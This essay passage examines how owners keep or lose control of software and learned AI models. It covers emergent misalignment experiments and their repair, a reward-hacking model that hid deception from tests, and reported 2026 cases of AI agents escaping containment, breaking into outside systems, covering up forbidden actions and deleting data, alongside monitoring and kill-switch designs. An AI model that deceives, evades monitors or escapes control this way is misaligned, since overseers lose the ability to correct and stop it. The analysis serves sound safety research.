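Knight's accident was also complex and tightly coupled. A reused flag, a forgotten feature and an incomplete update combined to produce about 1,500 trades a second while the staff looked for the cause. But the accident fails Perrow's test, because Knight had no enforced limit on its trading, though a rule required one. Such a limit would have worked without anyone foreseeing that combination of mistakes.

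That supports the main criticism from Dulac and colleagues, who accept Perrow's two properties but find his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and overlooks interlocks, simpler designs and looser connections between parts. Engineers can also limit the consequences of an accident without predicting its cause, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats. The criticism is a little unfair to Perrow, whose 2012 essay recommends dividing systems into modules so that a failure in one does not spread. He would abandon dangerous systems that cannot be divided this way, such as existing nuclear plants.

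### Four conditions for control

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the standard account of the Therac-25, later developed a general theory of accidents. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on its own, but can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to.

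One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day, a catalyst had just been added to the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water when a sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls alone, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air, although no component had failed.

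In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson describes a worse accident of this kind, at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands in 2014. When liquid rose too high in a vessel, an automatic protection system closed the route to the flare, the plant's outlet for waste gas. This kept the liquid out of the flare but trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. Like the cut-out switches on the Ethiopian aircraft, the protection system worked as designed but created a new danger for the people in charge.

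Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. A controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of how the system works, and a way to find out the system's current state. Access to the code helps with the model. A kill switch provides one way to affect the system, but it may not be the one the situation requires.

CrowdStrike met three of these conditions once it had found its mistake. It wanted the machines working again, it understood the fault, and it could tell from its sensors roughly how many machines were back online. But it had no way to act on computers that had already crashed. The Ethiopian crew were worse off. They had a clear goal, but the captain's instruments were misleading, nobody had taught the pilots MCAS's timing, and the cut-out switches removed their fastest way to move the stabilizer.

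The cases give mixed support to another of Leveson's claims, that software usually causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. MCAS is a good example, because it responded to a false reading just as Boeing had designed it to respond to a true one. But nobody intended CrowdStrike's sensor to look for a 21st value in a list of 20, and the race conditions at AECL, GE and AWS were also unintended. Eight selected cases can't refute a general claim about software losses, but they suggest that ordinary coding errors still matter.

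The four conditions are also easier to apply after an accident than before one, because investigators can describe almost any failure as a lack of information or of a way to act. The list is most useful as a set of questions about a particular design, such as whether the owner could still reach the system after a crash.

### Who watches the alarms?

Twenty years before FirstEnergy's alarms stalled, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Experiments had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on an automatic alarm, and they have no good way to know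 when it has failed.

Bainbridge recommended automatic systems that fail obviously, and "alarms on alarms" where people must notice a rare event quickly. FirstEnergy had neither. She also warned that skills fade without practice, so the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. FirstEnergy's operators had never used a simulator. Her account closely matches what happened in the control room, but it doesn't cover the part trees played in the blackout.

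The Therac-25 fits less neatly. Bainbridge expected operators who faced frequent alarms to gain plenty of experience in controlling a process and thinking about it. That happens only if operators can learn something from the alarms. Some Therac-25 operators saw about 40 malfunctions a day, but the messages were cryptic and a single key cleared them, so the operators mainly practised pressing that key.

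Bainbridge also gives criteria for when a human stop is good enough. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop itself. A manual shutdown is usable if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that takes only seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes, as Perrow does, that nobody should build the system. The crew of an aircraft in flight cannot simply shut it down, so they have to stabilise it.

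By this reasoning, the Therac-25 and Knight's router both needed automatic limits. Ohio's grid could have relied on its operators, who had an hour to act, if they had been trained and had switches that worked remotely. The MAX needed a dependable way to move the stabilizer back, as well as a way to disconnect the software.

### Successes that leave no report

A collection of disasters makes loss of control look common because nobody writes reports about the software that stayed under control. CrowdStrike releases 10 to 12 updates a day, or about 4,000 a year. If one of those goes disastrously wrong, the company has still kept control of more than 99.9% of the year's updates.

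One success is well documented because it happened during a failure. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as trading became heavier. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found in *The Flash Crash* that the futures fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

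At that moment, an automatic check at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the futures for five seconds. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff at the CFTC and SEC, the regulators of futures and shares, explains how the check works. Many investors leave "stop-loss" orders, which become orders to sell once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The exchange pauses trading if such a chain would move the price outside a preset range, which for these futures was six points either way, or roughly half a percent.

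Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied, and the futures rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Nobody had to diagnose the problem during the five-second pause, and the regulators did not publish their full explanation until 30 September. The exchange did not own the selling program and did not need to read its code.

Prices might have recovered without the pause, which covered only the futures. The regulators' final report, quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, counted more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. In their preliminary report, the CFTC and SEC had not determined whether a separate slowdown at the New York Stock Exchange had made matters worse by sending orders to exchanges with fewer buyers. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second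 pause had worked well but could be too short if major news moved the market.

The same check had paused these futures several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008, according to the CFTC and SEC. A list of disasters leaves out pauses like these. The eight cases can still show how owners lose control. The success in 2010 is consistent with them, because it came from an automatic limit that worked without a person having to notice the problem, understand it or decide what to do.

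### Would better management have been enough?

Better management would have prevented much of the harm, so most of the cases were not normal accidents by Perrow's standard. AECL left out interlocks, FirstEnergy let trees grow under its lines, Knight did not enforce its own limit, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

Some organisations run dangerous operations with few accidents. Researchers who studied several of them, including aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, credited their safety to habits such as agreeing on priorities and learning from near misses. Dulac and colleagues, who discuss this research, argue that these operations also leave room for mistakes. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct an error before it endangers anyone. Knight's staff had no such margin once trading began, so good habits would have helped them most before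 the market opened, when they could still have built in a limit.

Careful people can also miss a serious hazard, even in a thorough review. Leveson describes one such case, which she uses to promote her own method of analysis. At a fertilizer plant, a qualified team led by specialists with decades of experience reviewed a system for hazards before it went into operation, and independent reviewers checked the results. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for one gas valve, and the omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. Google had also taken precautions, releasing its code in stages and building a switch for it, but still had a long outage.

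Safeguards can also weaken over time. Leveson argues that this tends to happen as people adapt to pressure to work faster and more cheaply. Before the 1984 disaster at the Bhopal chemical plant in India, the owners had cut staff, put off maintenance and run the plant without refrigeration. Together, these decisions left it with little protection against a small mistake.

Blaming management also implies that owning the code and having a switch were not enough to give the owners control, because they needed interlocks, drills, staged releases and managers who were willing to stop as well.

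### Engineers found the faults in the end

Readable code let engineers find and repair nearly all of these faults. The main exception is the Therac-25, because nobody established what caused its three overdoses in 1985. The repairs also protected people. The new version of MCAS stays off when the two vanes differ widely, as they did on both flights that crashed, and GE sent its alarm correction to more than 100 utilities.

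If faster debugging had let someone understand each fault as soon as anyone noticed it, the Ethiopian crew would still have gained nothing, because Boeing already understood the fault. Google would have saved about eight minutes, and AWS perhaps more. CrowdStrike might have withdrawn its file sooner and spared some machines, but the rest would still have needed days of repairs. FirstEnergy's operators would have had 24 minutes left to act, with little training and few remote switches.

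The clearest cases of avoidable harm were at AECL and Knight. An explanation of the first overdose at Tyler would have spared the patient who died after the second, and an explanation in 1985 might have spared others. About $410 million of Knight's loss, by the steady-rate estimate, came after the exchange phoned.

Both companies kept their systems in use while they looked for the fault. Taking the Therac-25 out of service or disconnecting Knight's router would have prevented the same later harm as faster debugging, without any diagnosis. Fast debugging therefore mattered most where the owners would not stop the system until they knew what was wrong.

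For written software, the cases suggest that being able to read and repair a program helps its owners prevent the next accident, but limiting one already under way usually depends on a stop that works in time and leaves the system in a safe state. For example, the cut-out switches saved the Lion Air flight on 28 October 2018, when the crew could still turn the trim wheel by hand, and Google's red button ended the crashes in Service Control, although recovery took longer.

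## Finding and repairing a fault in a learned model

To fix a fault in written software, engineers reproduce it, locate the cause, repair it and check the repair. Readable code helps with most of these steps, though less with reproducing a race condition. Some researchers think the owner of a learned model is in a better position to find and repair faults, even though the model has billions of weights and no written rules.

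### Why AI might be easy to control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the best-known case for this in *AI is easy to control* (2023), an essay that puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Belrose had introduced the central argument a few months earlier in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Parents and teachers cannot see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on crude tools such as rewards and good examples, yet most children turn out reasonably well. An AI's developers can read and change every number inside it, and they can use gradient descent to calculate which changes will improve its behaviour.

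A model that multiplies its input by a single weight, w, shows how gradient descent works. For an input of 2 the developers want an output of 10, but w is 3, so the output is 6. They measure the error as the square of the gap, (2w − 10)², which is 16. The slope of the error is 4(2w − 10), or −16, which means the error falls as w rises. The training program therefore raises w by a small fraction of the slope's size, say 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. This brings w to 3.8, the output to 7.6 and the error down to 5.76. The next step raises w to 4.28, and further steps bring it close to 5, where the error is zero. In a large model, the same calculation gives a slope for each of billions of weights at once, and nobody has to know what any of them does.

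Belrose thinks this process is almost impossible to trick. A secret plan to kill people would have to exist somewhere in the weights, and training would probably weaken it because the plan does nothing to improve the model's performance.

In *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse*, Pope describes further advantages for experimenters. They can return an AI to its exact state before an experiment and try something else. They also choose all its training data and rewards and can test the result in millions of situations, which no school can do with a pupil.

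*Quick takes on AI is easy to control* raises the objection that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding" what happens inside a model. Pope replied that this missed the point because the argument was about adjusting a model by training, which works even if the person doing it doesn't understand how the model functions internally.

Pope's reply makes the argument much stronger because it removes the need to locate the fault. FirstEnergy restored its alarms by restarting its computers, weeks before anyone found the bug, and retraining might work similarly. But the argument then depends heavily on developers being able to notice and measure the fault before training can reduce it, and to tell afterwards whether it has gone.

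### A fault made on purpose

Researchers have now publicly taken one fault through all four steps. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this "emergent misalignment".

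*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two comparisons in which fine-tuning did not cause broad misalignment. One used secure code, and the other used insecure code that the request presented as educational. The misalignment therefore seems to have depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

The fault is easy to reproduce. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with insecure code and then with bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or encouraged something illegal or unethical. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, but the matching sets of good advice did not. When a user needed money quickly, the original GPT-4o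 suggested freelance work, while the version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Subtle errors did slightly more damage than absurd ones. They are also harder to spot, so skimming the training data is a less reliable way to prevent the fault.

The researchers also produced the fault without showing a model any bad answers. They used reinforcement learning on another OpenAI model, o3-mini, and gave it higher scores for wrong answers. The fault doesn't require a very large model either. Wang and colleagues cite another team's finding that a model with 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent.

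Pope's claim about repeatable experiments holds up well here. Unlike the race conditions in the Therac-25 and GE's alarm program, this fault does not depend on unlucky timing. A chatbot's answers vary because the program running the model usually picks each word partly at random. But its owner can ask the same question a thousand times from the same starting point and count the bad answers.

Rare faults are harder to reproduce. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about nine times in ten. At the same rate, a service that handles 500 million conversations a week would produce 50,000 dangerous ones. To reproduce an agent's fault, the owner also needs to recreate the agent's surroundings. A test of the PocketOS agent without the stray token, for example, would not have shown the problem.

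In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out another limit. Today's language models do not change their weights while they work, so an experimenter can always start again with the same model. A future AI that kept learning, as people do, would be slightly different after each experiment. Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to learn this way. Belrose and Pope's argument about repeatable tests would then require developers to freeze or restore the AI before each trial.

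### One feature out of 2.1 million

Byrnes also explains how much harder it is to find the cause of a behavior in a learned model than in ordinary software. If a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, finding a satisfying reason why it did not answer "banana" might take decades. If the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, reliably does something odd, its developers can usually explain it quickly, often in minutes. Byrnes accepts that some bugs take years of work, but thinks they make good stories partly because they are so rare. GE's eight-week search would be an example of these rare cases.

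Researchers can still partly trace a learned behaviour to its source. While a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few patterns, or "features", chosen from a very large set. Researchers work out what a feature represents, such as sarcasm, by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

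Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the cause of emergent misalignment:

1. They ran the 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning and measured how much each feature's activity changed.
2. They ranked the features by the increase and kept the top 1,000.
3. They "steered" the model with each of these, which means adding the feature's pattern to the activations to strengthen it, or subtracting the pattern to weaken it.
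4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment. Strengthening one of these made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.
5. They read the texts that activated these ten most strongly.

The most powerful feature, which the team named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Several others related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

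This may explain why training on bad code affects much more than the code a model writes. GPT-4o learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, some of them unpleasant. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens whatever makes insecure code more likely, and one efficient way to do that is to strengthen a character who gives harmful advice. The model then also shows more of that character's other bad habits.

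Two papers support this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant pattern in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it more likely that the pattern causes the misalignment rather than just reflecting it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with public weights. By steering single features, they made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of answers and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

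In at least this case, then, access to the weights let researchers locate a cause. They could not have steered GPT-4o through its chat window. But the cause they found is much less specific than a faulty line of code, because it involves several features that grow stronger and others that grow weaker. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that restoring the features weakened by the harmful training can correct the model. Many of those features, however, cause little misalignment when researchers weaken them in a healthy model.

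OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls steering a "blunt instrument" because pushing hard enough to change the model's behaviour sometimes makes its answers incoherent or cuts them short. Steering removed almost all the misalignment caused by insecure code but was less effective on a model that had learned to give bad legal advice.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what the model was doing wrong, had questions that brought it out, and could compare the model with a healthy version from just before a short period of training. The flattering GPT-4o update, which combined several changes, was a harder case.

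To see how much their advance knowledge mattered, the team repeated the ranking without the 44 questions, using only the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic features still ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million. An investigator who knew nothing about the fault could have read those 100 features and perhaps become suspicious. But the team did not test whether someone could then identify which features caused harm without knowing what harm to measure.

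### Two teams give up on complete explanations

A programmer can trace a value through code line by line to see how it produces the final result. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to do something similar for a whole model by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

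This is partly because a complete account has proved hard to get. Lindsey also describes growing demand for partial answers. Anthropic's models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less useful for finding out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

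Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports the decision with an example from Anthropic. Researchers there were studying whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested, and found that simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

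Some newer tools don't try to explain the mechanism. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary sentences. According to Lindsey, the company now uses monitors based on these translations on its deployed models, although they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. An investigator could use a translation to learn what a model was representing when it deleted a file, which would be much better evidence than the apologies that Replit's and PocketOS's agents wrote afterwards. The translation could still be wrong, because it also comes from a learned model.

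Two of the leading teams have concluded that complete explanations are not the best use of their time for now. This undercuts the common assumption that a company must understand its model because it owns all the numbers. Complete explanations may still be possible, and the teams' conclusion has little bearing on Pope's version of the argument, which never depended on them.

### Repair with 120 examples

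The best evidence for Belrose and Pope's view is a repair by Wang and colleagues. They took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After only 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, and that figure came from a single ambiguous answer.

Training on good medical advice for a similarly short period worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. The developers needed the weights, some correct examples and a few minutes of gradient descent, more or less as Pope had said, but they did not have to find the toxic persona or know that it existed.

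The repair was less complete than it appears from these scores. When the team tested a wider range of bad behaviour, every kind of it declined, but some kinds were still above their original level when training ended. Retraining on medical advice mostly stopped the fault from spreading to other subjects, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

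Wang and colleagues also studied a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI keeps for internal tests and never trained to refuse harmful requests. This version sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject, and fine-tuning it on harmless, ordinary human-written answers made the problem worse. The researchers warn that their quick repair applies to this particular kind of misalignment and may not work on others.

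A learned model applies what it learns from a few examples to situations that the examples do not cover. This accounts for both the fault and the repair, and it makes retraining powerful but hard to predict. When AECL changed the Therac-25's counter, an engineer could search the program for every other place that used it. A training step slightly changes a huge number of weights, and nobody can list the behaviours that depend on them, so the only practical way to find out what else has changed is to test the new model.

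Developers can avoid this kind of repair if they still have a sound earlier version to restore, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### A model that scored zero

Wang and colleagues also trained a model that learned to cheat at programming tasks by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. Its misalignment score on the 44 questions was 0%, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight. The questions did not cover those behaviours, so a developer who relied on the questions would have released the model.

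A slightly larger version of the earlier toy model shows how this can happen. Its output is ua + vb, where u and v are weights, input a represents the evidence for a claim, and input b represents the user's opinion. The developers want an output of 5a, which depends only on the evidence. But the user is right in every training example, so a and b are always equal, and any pair of weights that adds up to 5 gives the correct output for all of them.

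| u (evidence) | v (opinion) | Error in training | Output when a = 1 and b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5, as intended |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0, pure flattery |

The slope of the error is zero for all three pairs, so gradient descent does not move the weights from one pair to another. Further tests do not help if the user is right in those too. The developers can read both weights, which immediately reveals the fault in a model this small but would not in a model with billions of weights.

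Belrose replies that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution, and that a secret murder plot is more complicated than honest good behaviour. That may well be true, but the argument is less reassuring about ordinary faults. One common way to encourage simplicity is to penalise large weights. In the toy model, this would select weights of 2.5 and 2.5, with half the total on flattery. Adding examples in which the user is wrong would solve the problem completely, but only if someone thinks to add them.

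Conventional programs can also pass misleading tests, as CrowdStrike's sensor did. But once engineers knew that the sensor supplied 20 values instead of 21, they could tell exactly which rules would cause a crash. By contrast, developers who find one bad answer from a learned model usually cannot tell which other questions will produce it.

Here access to the weights gives developers a second source of evidence. The toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating model, despite its perfect score on the 44 questions. Wang and colleagues found the same thing when they mixed small amounts of bad data into a good training set. With only 5% bad data, the feature was already substantially more active when the misalignment score was still zero. The score began to rise when a quarter of the data was bad for medical advice, and three-quarters for code. A developer monitoring the feature would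 have had a warning that reading the model's answers could not have provided. The warning depends on having already found the right feature, in this case by studying openly misaligned models.

Tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. *Quick takes on AI is easy to control* predicts that a capable AI will find ways to distinguish a simulation from a real opportunity. Anthropic has already made its automated tests more realistic to counter this problem. In January 2026 the company also reported that its pre-release checks can catch a model trained to overtly sabotage it. That is a useful minimum standard, but a model that misbehaved only outside tests would be much harder to catch.

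### What Rice's theorem rules out

Testing can miss faults, and no tool can correctly determine for every program whether it is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem shows that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do and some programs have it while others don't.

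Suppose a checker could tell whether any program will ever delete a file. We could take a program that deletes nothing and add an instruction at the end to delete one file. The altered program would delete the file only if the original part finished running, so the checker could tell whether the original program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so no such checker can exist.

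The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers rarely need one. They can prove that the ten-line program for watering a garden never deletes a file, because it contains no instruction that could. They can also build a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and rewrite their programs until it gives a definite answer. The theorem also concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real machine has a limited number of possible states, so someone could in principle check them all, though this would usually take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

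A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word, and its owner can limit the length of the answer, so it always finishes. Rice's theorem therefore does not rule out verifying it. The difficulty is the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 fragments each, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Rice's theorem becomes more relevant when an AI agent writes and runs its own programs, because a checker would have to handle any program the agent might write.

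### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proving properties of ordinary software has recently become much more practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). Such work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

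Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the libraries came from a Google project that tests open-source software by "fuzzing", which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd or random inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements and proved that no input would cause a crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

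A proof can cover every possible input because it doesn't check them one at a time. If a program reads an item from a list only after checking that the item's position is within the list, one short argument applies to every position. If the check is missing, the argument fails at that point, and the engineer knows where to look. An attempt to prove that CrowdStrike's sensor never read past the end of its list would have failed at the 21st value. In the same way, Claude's attempts at proofs exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

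This works without anyone having to trust Claude. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a separate program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid step in a proof. If the checker rejects a language model's proof, the model has to try again. The checker is small, and people have verified it separately.

Anthropic's proofs show only that test programs built from the libraries cannot crash with certain memory errors. They do not cover programs that do several things at once, so proofs like these would not have ruled out the race conditions at AECL, GE or AWS. Other formal methods can find such faults. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate one of the company's own software tools into formal mathematics, which led to 16 sets of corrections, some for race conditions.

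Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, also stress that a proof applies only to a particular description of the program and statement of what it should do. As proofs become easier to produce, writing the right statement becomes the hard part. Boeing could in theory have proved that MCAS always pushed the nose down when the angle reading was too high. The proof would have been correct and the aircraft would still have crashed, because the reading was false. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean many different things.

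For a learned model, the main obstacle is stating exactly what to prove. "Never reads past the end of the list" has an exact meaning, but nobody has an exact definition of flattery or bad advice that a proof checker could use. Even with a definition, the proof would have to deal with billions of weights that no programmer arranged to make it easier. Engineers can, however, prove things about the written software around the model. Railway, for example, could try to prove that its system never erases a customer's data within 48 hours of a request to delete it, no matter which agent sends the request or why.

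## Kill switches for AI systems

A company that cannot prove what its model will do may still be able to stop it. In a factory, one switch can shut off every machine. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that such a switch for AI is "more of an aspiration than a reality". A popular model runs on many computers at once, and different companies may own the computers, the model and the app that people use.

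### Where to switch off an AI

In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji place possible stops at levels from chips and buildings up to software and networks. Four layers are enough to show how the choices differ.

| Layer | A typical stop | Who could act | What else would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
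| Application | End an agent's session or cancel its passwords | The business using the agent, or the company that built it | The agent's other tasks |
| Running model | Stop the model from answering | The developer | Every app that relies on the model |
| Cloud service | Suspend the account that runs the model | The cloud company | The account holder's other programs |
| Data centre | Cut the power or the network connection | The operator of the building | Other customers' work in the same building |

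Each layer also has mild and drastic options. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an operator can disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre, and that a network company can block one address or many. At the application layer, Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, which is part of the software company Salesforce. It can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. Unlike the freeze that Replit's agent ignored, it does not depend on the agent following an instruction.

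The company best able to stop an AI system may not be the one that made it. In the case of PocketOS, which makes car rental software, Cursor could have ended the agent's session, but Railway was better placed to block the deletion. Anthropic could have stopped the model from answering, but that would have interrupted everyone else using it.

The right layer also depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial chatbot, the developer can close the account or block the address. If an agent has escaped from a test without its owner noticing, companies that have never worked together may need to impose several broader stops at once.

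Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever orders a stop should first establish where the incident is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to check that it worked. This is sensible if there is time, but finding the least disruptive stop takes some diagnosis. Knight's staff spent most of their 45 minutes looking for the faulty part of their system, although disconnecting the whole router would have ended the trading. A company could limit this delay by setting a deadline in advance and using the broad stop if nobody has found a narrow one by then.

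### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI adopted a deadline of this kind in the summer of 2026. In July it had disclosed that its agents had escaped their intended controls and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules.

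On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. Its largest planned training run of that type remained on hold. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also stopped research jobs in which a leading model could run code or use tools with access to the internet. Staff reviewed each job before letting it resume.

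The new monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. They therefore need evidence to let the activity continue, whereas staff at Knight and FirstEnergy wanted to be sure of the problem before they took drastic action. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

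The next test came within five weeks, on 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and it took two and a half more hours for anyone to halt the job manually.

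Detection therefore took at most 15 minutes of an incident that lasted up to 2 hours 48 minutes. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the shutdown had worked, as FirstEnergy's computer staff had assumed that their restart had brought back the alarms. The company had a good alarm and a working manual stop, but nobody responded to the alarm by using the stop until hours later.

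OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. TechSpot adds that OpenAI abandoned the training of the model involved and planned a new run. This meant OpenAI didn't have to find and repair whatever the model had learned, but it lost the work already done.

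OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that other agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites that summer. In one case, agents took information the Securities and Exchange Commission had already made public and posted it elsewhere. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that these incidents did not appear to expose any non-public information. OpenAI told Condon it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

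### What 35 seconds would have meant at Knight

OpenAI's *Control Room* later described a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training and evaluation, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and model output stops if the system itself goes down.

Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.46 million a second. At that rate, a kill switch that took 35 seconds to work would have let through another $86 million of positions, at a loss of about $6 million. Knight actually lost more than $460 million, so a switch this fast would have saved it a great deal of money if someone had used it in the first few minutes.

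But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job. OpenAI's August rules set a target of 30 minutes for an alert after the monitoring picks up something worrying, then allow staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An incident that used all of that time would last an hour and 35 seconds, and the switch would account for only 1% of the delay. By then, Knight's router would have built up about $9 billion of positions, more than it did in the real accident.

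The comparison also assumes that harm accumulates steadily, which may not be true of an agent. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. Even if someone had decided to stop it the instant it began, a 35-second halt could have come 26 seconds too late. Stopping a model's output also doesn't cancel a command that another computer has already accepted. Control Room covers OpenAI's research computers, so the figure doesn't measure how quickly the company could stop a customer's agent.

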